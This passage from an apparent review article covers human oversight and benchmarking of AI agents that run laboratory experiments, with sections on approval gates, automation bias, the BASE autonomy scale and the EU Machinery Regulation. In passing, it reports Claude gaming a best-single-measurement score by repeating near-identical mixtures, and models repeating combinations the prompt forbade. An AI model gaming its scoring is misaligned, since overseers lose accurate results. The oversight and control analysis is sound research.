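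Many actions put far less at risk. The tuning system reversed any setting that broke the lock, so L for such a setting was close to zero, and asking a supervisor about it at two in the morning would gain almost nothing. For the qPCR run, W is the larger problem because the sample can spoil during the wait.

The blog post counts an approval requirement as a working control if it blocks the action until someone answers. But according to the post, Claude stopped before actions it judged risky, which is weaker protection than a rule in code because a model won't ask about a danger it doesn't recognise. At Genentech, Claude kept retrying in the foaming well until the researchers stepped in.

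Code could be used to determine which requests have to wait. The post recommends approving limits in advance, which it calls bounded delegation, and referring meaningful departures from them to a person. The laboratory has to define "meaningful" before staff leave, for example by deciding whether an agent may discard a plate and halve the top concentration, as the one at Carnegie Mellon did.

### How often do people notice?

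An approval is only useful if the person notices the mistake, and there is little laboratory evidence on whether people do. The AutoLabs tests come closest to measuring this. Even the systems engineer, who knew the robot well, overlooked several wrong settings in them. An expert who misses such details under good conditions is unlikely to do better when tired and approving requests at night.

People caught serious mistakes at QuEra and Genentech. But they were taking part in new trials and watching closely, so these cases are weak evidence of how well the same people would catch mistakes after three months of routine operation.

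Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it. Much of the research on it comes from other fields, especially aviation and medicine, where working conditions are different, so the error rates may not apply to a laboratory. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* similarly warns that a supervisor who has to approve every routine step may start to approve by reflex. It presents this as a risk to design against and offers no measurements.

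The warning is plausible because habitual approval is hard to distinguish from careful review. If 2 of 400 requests are wrong, a supervisor who approves all 400 without reading them is right 99.5 percent of the time. Until a wrong request reaches an instrument, the event log will look much like a careful supervisor's, except perhaps for the response times.

A laboratory can measure how often its supervisor catches wrong requests by mixing a few deliberately wrong ones into the normal ones and counting how many the supervisor refuses. Code should block the test requests from reaching the equipment. Twenty are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rule one out. A supervisor who refuses all twenty could still miss up to about 14 percent of such errors in the long run (with 95 percent confidence). The test should include scientific mistakes, such as a missing control, as well as values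 that are obviously out of range.

### Repairs from bed at the A-Lab

At the A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix powders, bake them and measure the products, and each result feeds into the next experiment. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the work halts if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out after midnight. If the robots can't reset themselves, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

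This avoids some of QuEra's lost hours if the student wakes up. The work has already halted by then, so the student usually has more time to think than someone with a stop button, although a half-finished sample may not keep until morning. The student can see only what the cameras cover, and can do little from home about powder on the floor. Someone must also still be on call at night. Sisson doesn't say how often the alerts come or how many of the repairs succeed.

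Every fault in this description stops the machines. A wrong interpretation of an X-ray measurement would not stop them, so it would not wake anybody. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Sisson, the journal later corrected the paper, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. The team and the journal's reviewers had let those claims through, although they had far more time to check them than a student has at three in the morning.

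### The BASE scale: why a national facility might refuse full autonomy

Mistakes cost much more at a national facility, where researchers from many institutions share a particle accelerator and its instruments. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, proposes a scale for such places, called BASE:

| Level | Who decides what |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person does everything |
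| 1 | A fixed script runs, whatever happens to the sample |
| 2 | The system adjusts the measurement using simple signals, such as brightness |
| 3 | The system interprets the data and looks for features that the user has defined, within approved conditions |
| 4 | The system plans a campaign over many samples, and a person can veto significant changes |
| 5 | The system forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its theory without human intervention |

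Le Houx accepts Level 5 as a goal for laboratories that own their equipment, but calls it an "unacceptable operational risk" for multi-user national facilities. Le Houx argues that an agent that controls hardware can drive a motor into a detector, damage the equipment around the sample or cause a loss of the beam. Repairs are expensive, and the instrument stands idle during them. The experiments also differ so much that testing an agent on one is little help in predicting how it will perform on the next. Visiting teams get only 48 to 96 hours, which is too short to train an agent on the instrument, so it has to work at once. Because the agent acts probabilistically, nobody can predict its behaviour as they can a script's.

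Le Houx therefore wants every Level 4 agent to have a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough for a particular use. An agent would have to pass tests on a simulated instrument before it could send commands to the real one. The facility would also install hardware interlocks that block unsafe movements whatever the agent commands. Experiments that explore unknown kinds of failure would stay at Level 3, with a person validating the results, because an agent that favors surprising data might pursue a detector fault.

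The veto at Level 4 can't cover every movement. Le Houx gives the example of an instrument that has to follow a crack to within 100 nanometres as it grows by one micrometre per second. The crack covers that distance in 100 milliseconds. With a safety factor of ten, the system has 10 milliseconds to read the detector, interpret the data and move, which is too fast for a person to approve each movement. A human can decide which sample comes next or whether to change the strategy, but the interlocks have to prevent collisions.

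The same difficulty affects the fallback at Level 3, where the system returns control to a person when conditions leave the approved range. This only helps if someone is present, understands the situation and has time to act. If the control room is empty at night, the system also needs a safe state it can reach on its own.

Le Houx also proposes a rule for who pays when an agent damages the hardware. It compares what happened with what the simulator predicted:

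```
gap = -ln(probability the simulator gave to what happened)

gap above an agreed limit: the facility is liable
otherwise:                 the user is liable
```

Suppose the limit is 5. If the simulator gave a collision a 20 percent chance, the gap is 1.6 and the user is liable for ignoring the warning. If it gave a chance of 1 in 10,000, the gap is 9.2 and the facility is liable for a misleading simulator. This makes the human's responsibility unusually concrete, but it can conflict with another rule in the same paper, which makes the facility liable whenever its interlocks fail to reject an unsafe command. If an agent ignores a predicted collision and the interlock also fails, the user is liable under the first rule and the facility under the second.

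The argument against Level 5 is strongest where one mistake could close an instrument that hundreds of people need. But it rests on how damaging and varied failures could be, and Le Houx doesn't report how often autonomous systems or human operators cause such damage. The example of Level 5 is also doubtful. Le Houx cites the A-Lab as running its scientific loop entirely without human supervision, but Sisson describes students who repair it at night and people who decide what it should test next.

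### The case for working unattended

A laboratory can leave a narrow, well-tested task unattended and still keep people in charge of the research. QuEra's relocking script, for example, runs with nobody in the building, but it forms no hypotheses and would probably count as Level 2. Objections to Level 5 therefore don't determine whether machines should run overnight.

Many experiments don't fit into a working day. Zihao Song, the doctoral student behind the qPCR agent, described plate changes at four in the morning. Song estimated that designing a protein on a computer can cost about a cent, while testing one at the bench costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour. If every machine needs an attendant, most of those designs will never be tested.

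Expert time is scarce too. Before the tuning, QuEra's laser lost its lock so often that restoring it by hand each time would have taken a specialist about three to six hours out of every 24. The actual burden was smaller because QuEra already had automatic recovery for common disturbances. But each new generation of its machines contains more lasers, and future customers may not have a laser physicist nearby.

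Le Houx rejects Level 5 for shared facilities but also describes how operators make worse decisions during long shifts and miss brief events. Fixed scripts avoid fatigue but may record a damaged sample for hours. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* therefore argues for comparing an automated workflow with the real manual one, including its failure rate, delays and staffing costs, rather than with a flawless human operator.

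A comparison of manual and automated error rates is still mostly missing. The post gives no failure rate for manual work, and QuEra reports how long an expert needs to restore the lock but not how often the expert succeeds. Laboratories that want to justify unattended operation should record their manual errors before they change the workflow, so that they can compare them with the machine's.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

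Some oversight will come from outside the laboratory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machinery. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) gives 20 January 2027 as the date of general application, though some provisions apply earlier.

The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. Software that its maker sells separately can be a "safety component" if it performs such a function and its failure would endanger people. A program that slows a robot arm when someone approaches could qualify. An execution gate that only protects a sample or enforces a budget would not, because its failure would not endanger anyone.

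The regulation requires special conformity assessment procedures for certain categories of machinery listed in an annex. The European Commission can place a category under the stricter part of that list if it presents a serious inherent risk and, for instance, the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. The Next Web reports that the regulation covers AI-based safety functions and machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" for the first time. For high-risk categories, the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity will no longer be enough, and the manufacturer will have to involve a notified body, an officially designated assessment organisation.

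A fixed speed limit on a robot arm is ordinary code, even if the program controlling the arm is a language model. Writing such a limit in a Model Hardware Standard file may still create a regulated safety component, as The Next Web suggests. But the rules on AI-based safety functions would apply more clearly to a model that itself decides when the arm must slow down for a person. A model that only chooses the next experiment doesn't perform a safety function.

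Laboratories are only partly exempt. The regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A robot that a research group builds for one six-month study would seem to fit this exclusion. A standard liquid handler bought from a catalogue and installed permanently would not, even if the buyer is a university. The regulation's list of definitions gives no time limit for "temporary". Claude-Light falls outside the regulation because it has no moving parts, and the regulation defines machinery as having at least one.

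A laboratory can also become a manufacturer without selling anything, because the definition includes anyone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use. Several machines count together as machinery if someone arranges and controls them to work as a whole, so a permanent line that joins a robot arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader could qualify. The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a change, which can be purely digital, that the manufacturer didn't foresee, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes additional protection necessary. Connecting a language model to an existing arm could be such a change if the arm then moves in ways that its guards don't cover.

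## Does giving the model more control produce better experiments?

Execution gates, event logs and supervisors all take time and money. A laboratory might accept that if a model that chooses the experiments found better results than simpler software, or found them sooner. Many published successes don't show either advantage, because nobody ran the simpler software on the same problem.

### What a fair comparison needs

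Suppose a laboratory can make only 20 measurements to find the best of 100 reaction mixtures. A language model could choose them one by one, a fixed schedule could list all 20 in advance, a simple rule could always test a mixture close to the best one so far, or a conventional optimiser could calculate each choice. A fair test gives each method the same information, 20 measurements and the same scoring. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar test for their Toronto system, with random selection as a further comparison.

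The hardest condition to meet is giving the language model and the optimiser equal information. A language model's training data includes chemistry, while an optimiser usually receives only numbers. The model's chemical knowledge is a real advantage, but it means the test measures that knowledge as well as search ability. In *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), a model proposed both the starting conditions for an optimiser and the range of conditions to search. The standard sampling method used for comparison covered a range of a different size, so the result combines the effects of the starting conditions and the range.

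### Bayesian optimisation

The conventional optimiser in most of these tests is Bayesian optimisation, the method behind the mobile robot chemist of 2020. Its statistical model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried condition, and a rule called the acquisition function balances promising conditions against uncertain ones. One common version is

```
score = prediction + 2 × uncertainty
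```

If mixture A has a predicted yield of 60 percent with an uncertainty of 2, and mixture B has 50 percent with an uncertainty of 10, their scores are 64 and 70. The optimiser therefore tries B, adds the result to its data and repeats the calculation.

In its basic form, the method has no general knowledge of chemistry. The robot chemist could add three dyes to its mixtures, and all three made the reaction worse. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (2026) that the optimiser had to learn this for each dye separately, because it had no concept of a dye. With 100 dyes, it would have considered them one by one, whereas a chemist or a language model might give up on dyes after the first few.

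### The Toronto replay: 23 campaigns on one plate

Liu and colleagues tested the Toronto agent's choices on a simulated instrument, again using Claude Opus 5. Each time the agent selected one of the plate's 28 wells, the simulated instrument returned the data recorded for that well. A campaign succeeded if the agent identified the best well, E4, which contained the most potassium permanganate.

| Injections allowed | Campaigns that identified E4 | Chance that a random selection includes E4 |
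|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 of 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically measured E4 at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. To save money, the team ran only one campaign at 20 injections and one at 28. With so few repeats, the success rates are rough. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37 percent, and with four injections per campaign, random selection would succeed in at least two of three campaigns about one time in eighteen. The results also come from a single plate and a single model.

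The replay did not include an optimiser for comparison, which matters more than the small numbers. Kumar and colleagues argue that random search is the wrong baseline for a language model, and that the useful studies compare the model with established methods under the same experimental budget. Liu and colleagues likewise call random selection a reference rather than a fair baseline.

Even a very simple schedule would have done well on this plate, which had six oxidant systems in four amounts each. Measuring the largest amount of each oxidant first would have found the best well, E4, within six injections. This example has the benefit of hindsight, because the best well might have contained a smaller amount. In that case, if permanganate had still led at its largest amount, three more injections would have covered its other wells, for a total of nine. The agent found E4 sooner than random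 order would on average, but the replay doesn't show that it can beat a simple schedule like this one.

The budget also changed how the agent searched. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and did not reach E4 until the 21st injection. This was a single campaign, but it suggests that researchers should tell an agent whether they want a quick answer or complete coverage.

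### When thinking takes longer than measuring

A model also needs time to choose. In the Toronto campaigns with 8 to 24 injections, the agent spent 10 to 24 minutes per campaign on reasoning, and the simulation assumed 15 minutes per injection. Finding E4 at the seventh injection instead of at 14.5 saves 7.5 injections:

```
15 minutes per injection:  7.5 × 15 = 112.5 minutes saved
                           10 to 24 minutes of reasoning
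                           net gain of about 88 to 102 minutes

1 minute per injection:    7.5 × 1 = 7.5 minutes saved
                           10 to 24 minutes of reasoning
                           net loss of about 2 to 17 minutes
```

Compared with random order, the agent breaks even when an injection takes between 1.3 and 3.2 minutes. The break-even point is probably somewhat lower, because the reasoning times cover whole campaigns and the agent had usually found E4 well before the end. However, the agent would save no time at any speed compared with the six-injection schedule.

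Claude-Light takes a reading in one or two seconds, so a program can try 20 settings before a model has chosen its second. But if every measurement used up part of a scarce sample, saving 7.5 measurements could justify a long wait even on a fast instrument.

### Models against optimisers on recorded reactions

The broadest comparison is *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, by MacKnight, Regio and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2025). They tested 18 language models, six versions of Bayesian optimisation and random selection on six sets of published reactions, running each method twenty times on each set. Chemists had already measured every combination, so the software could look up each result.

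The leading language models matched or beat the optimiser on the five sets with a single goal. Their advantage grew when there were many ingredients to choose from and fewer than 5 percent of the combinations worked well. Random selection came close to the maximum on one of the five sets, so that set was too easy to show a difference between the methods. The optimiser did better on the sixth set, which required more of one product and less of another.

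MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for complex choices among ingredients, and Bayesian optimisation for problems with several competing goals, unfamiliar chemistry or continuous settings such as temperature. The advice on continuous settings is plausible, but their data can't be used to confirm it, because every variable in the six datasets was a choice from a list. Some models also wasted attempts by repeating combinations, although the prompt prohibited this. The optimiser's code excluded repeats, and a similar check could block them for a language model.

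Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They shuffled the experimental results they gave the models, so that each result was paired with the wrong experiment. The models did just as well as with the correct results, although a method that learns from results should do worse. Conventional methods consistently beat the models on tasks involving genes and molecular properties.

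The two studies are compatible if the models relied mostly on prior knowledge. This knowledge helps a great deal with common reactions, even if the model learns little from the new data. It helps much less when the answer isn't in the literature, which is often why people run an experiment.

### A contest on a real robot

More recent models can learn from results, at least on a simple problem. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target's light absorption at three wavelengths. Either Bayesian optimisation or Claude Opus 5 chose the volumes for each campaign of 48 mixtures. The prompt called the variables x and y, so Claude didn't know the task involved colours and had to learn from the measurements. It could also write and run Python code.

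| Target | Mixtures until a match: optimiser | Mixtures until a match: Claude | Smallest error: optimiser | Smallest error: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | None in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

Claude matched every target sooner than the optimiser did, but the optimiser eventually got closer to the second target. Each method had only one campaign per target, and Qin and colleagues say that a firmer conclusion may need more experiments.

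Much of Claude's lead came from how it started. The optimiser's first 12 mixtures were random, whereas Claude's first five were equal parts of all four liquids and then each liquid alone. If we count only the mixtures after these, Claude's lead on the first two targets shrinks from 11 mixtures to 4. A programmer could easily give the optimiser the same five starting mixtures. The result on the third target is harder to explain this way, because the optimiser settled on a narrow range of reddish mixtures and never found a match.

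Claude's choice of curves may also have helped. The optimiser used a general-purpose statistical model with mostly default settings, while Claude fitted straight lines and several curves that level off at high concentrations. Claude had a Bayesian optimisation library available but never used it. A short conventional program that fitted the same curves would be a useful fourth method to compare.

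Claude exploited a weakness in the scoring, which was based on the single best measurement. Once it concluded that the remaining error was only noise, it kept repeating almost the same mixture to try for a lucky reading. This can improve the score without improving the recipe. To prevent this, the team could measure each method's final mixture several times and compare the averages.

Thinking time hardly mattered here, because Claude took 19 seconds per decision and the optimiser took 16, in a cycle of about four and a half minutes. The model calls cost roughly $7 per campaign.

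### Hybrids: who decides when to use the optimiser?

A laboratory can combine a language model with Bayesian optimisation. Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, put a language model inside the optimiser, where it makes the predictions and estimates their uncertainty. In *Agentic Resource Allocation for Batch Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization in Autonomous Materials Discovery* (2026), the model manages the resources of a simulated search for alloys when the budget or schedule is cut partway through.

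The Liverpool group's hybrid, BORA, switches between a language model and Bayesian optimisation. The language model proposes the first experiments, and the optimiser then takes over. If progress stalls and the uncertainty is high, the model can propose experiments again or pick from the optimiser's candidates. Cissé and colleagues tested BORA on a simulation of the robot chemist's ten-ingredient problem, with 150 experiments per run and twenty runs per method. The highest possible rate of hydrogen production was 28.4 micromoles per hour. Bayesian optimisation alone averaged 11.6 and never reached the maximum. BORA averaged 25.3 with OpenAI's o3 and 25.1 with GPT-5, and the GPT-5 version reached the maximum in nine runs.

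However, the language models had more information than the optimiser. They could search the web, and some found the group's earlier paper on the same reaction, which led them to avoid dyes and add bases, while the optimiser spent its first 50 experiments on random mixtures. A stronger version of the optimiser did better than the basic one but still did worse than the hybrids. In some settings, the language model alone did as well as the hybrid or better, especially when it chose one experiment at a time.

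A later trial from the same group used real robots and was less encouraging for the model. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues report it in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, and *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. With 25 variables and 160 experiments, a team of experts found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. The model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. But the experts spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, about 13 minutes per experiment, while the model needed about an hour in total and ran experiments twice as fast. It is unclear whether the model would have closed the gap by running twice as many experiments in the same calendar time.

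### La Agente Óptima: the model supervises the optimiser

Müller and colleagues built a system in which a language model sets up Bayesian optimisation and then mostly lets it run without intervening. The user describes the goal, and a specialist model writes a program that runs the loop. A second model monitors the program and steps in when something needs interpretation or the plan has to change.

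The team compared this design with three others on two tasks, using GPT-5.4 in all four designs. The first task was to maximise a mathematical function with many misleading peaks, scored from 0 to 1. The second was to find a high-yielding reaction among 1,728 recorded ones. Each design had three runs per task, with 60 attempts per run.

| Design | Score on the function | Runs that reached 90% yield, and average attempt | Cost per run |
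|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist model writes the program | 0.770 | 3 of 3, at attempt 25 | $1.61 |
| Main model writes the program | 0.557 | 3 of 3, at attempt 38 | $0.83 |
| Main model calls the optimiser at every step | 0.319 | 3 of 3, at attempt 45 | $1.42 |
| Main model writes its own optimiser | 0.411 | 1 of 3, at attempt 26 | $0.26 |

The second and third rows are the most direct test of whether more control helps. In both, the same model used the same optimisation service, through a program in the second row and through repeated tool calls in the third. It got better results at lower cost when it wrote the program and let it run. However, there were only three runs per task, and part of the difference may come from the model's lack of access to Python in the third row.

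Müller and colleagues then used the system on a real flow reactor, in which chemicals react while they are pumped through a tube. Over 23 valid experiments, the best yield rose from 30 to 58.8 percent. An earlier campaign that people directed, also with Bayesian optimisation, reached 70.9 percent in 50 experiments, and 63.9 percent by the time it had spent as much on consumables as the agent's campaign. But the agent's campaign cost 13 percent less overall, although the model calls cost more than the chemistry, and it used 39 percent as much starting material. In its first 20 experiments the agent also aimed to save reagents and light, and only the last three aimed at yield alone. This put it at a slight disadvantage on yield and an advantage on material use.

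In a second physical trial, the optimiser worked properly, but the model's program gave it misleading data. The goal was a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. The program recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, the worst possible value. Two measurements near the best mixtures found so far failed because a lamp had shifted and the camera couldn't detect the droplet's outline, so the optimiser treated a promising region as a bad one. When the model reviewed the results, it identified the mistake and proposed treating failures as missing data. After the operator agreed, it restarted with the 18 valid measurements. The model chose the mixture for the last experiment itself and got 67.8 degrees, the best result of the campaign but still outside the target range.

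### Better results or a quicker set-up?

Many reported successes are reductions in set-up time rather than better experiments. At Carnegie Mellon, setting up the drivers and coordinating software took about eight hours instead of several weeks, but that doesn't show whether the dose-response curves were better than a technician's. QuEra reported that its relocking script both took less work to write and had a much higher success rate. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported a better result, a lower cost per gram of protein, but improved biological materials contributed to it.

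Using a model can save programming time once, while a well-tuned optimiser can save experiments in every campaign. Suppose a model saves 30 hours of programming, but each of its campaigns needs five more experiments than the optimiser would, at one hour per experiment. After six campaigns, the extra experiments have used up the 30 hours. In this case, a laboratory that runs the workflow twice should use the model, and one that runs it every week should spend the time programming the optimiser.

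A model can also save set-up time without choosing the experiments. In La Agente Óptima, the model writes the program and the optimiser makes most of the choices. Qin and colleagues suggest that their agent, which chose every mixture, may reduce the work of writing and tuning an optimiser, but they don't report how long either method took to set up.

Some laboratories can't realistically use a tuned optimiser. Müller and colleagues point out that connecting one to an instrument and interpreting its choices usually takes programming and optimisation skills that many scientists don't have. If such a laboratory would otherwise adjust its reactions by hand, the model should be compared with manual work, and it could still be an improvement even if it performs worse than a specialist's optimiser.
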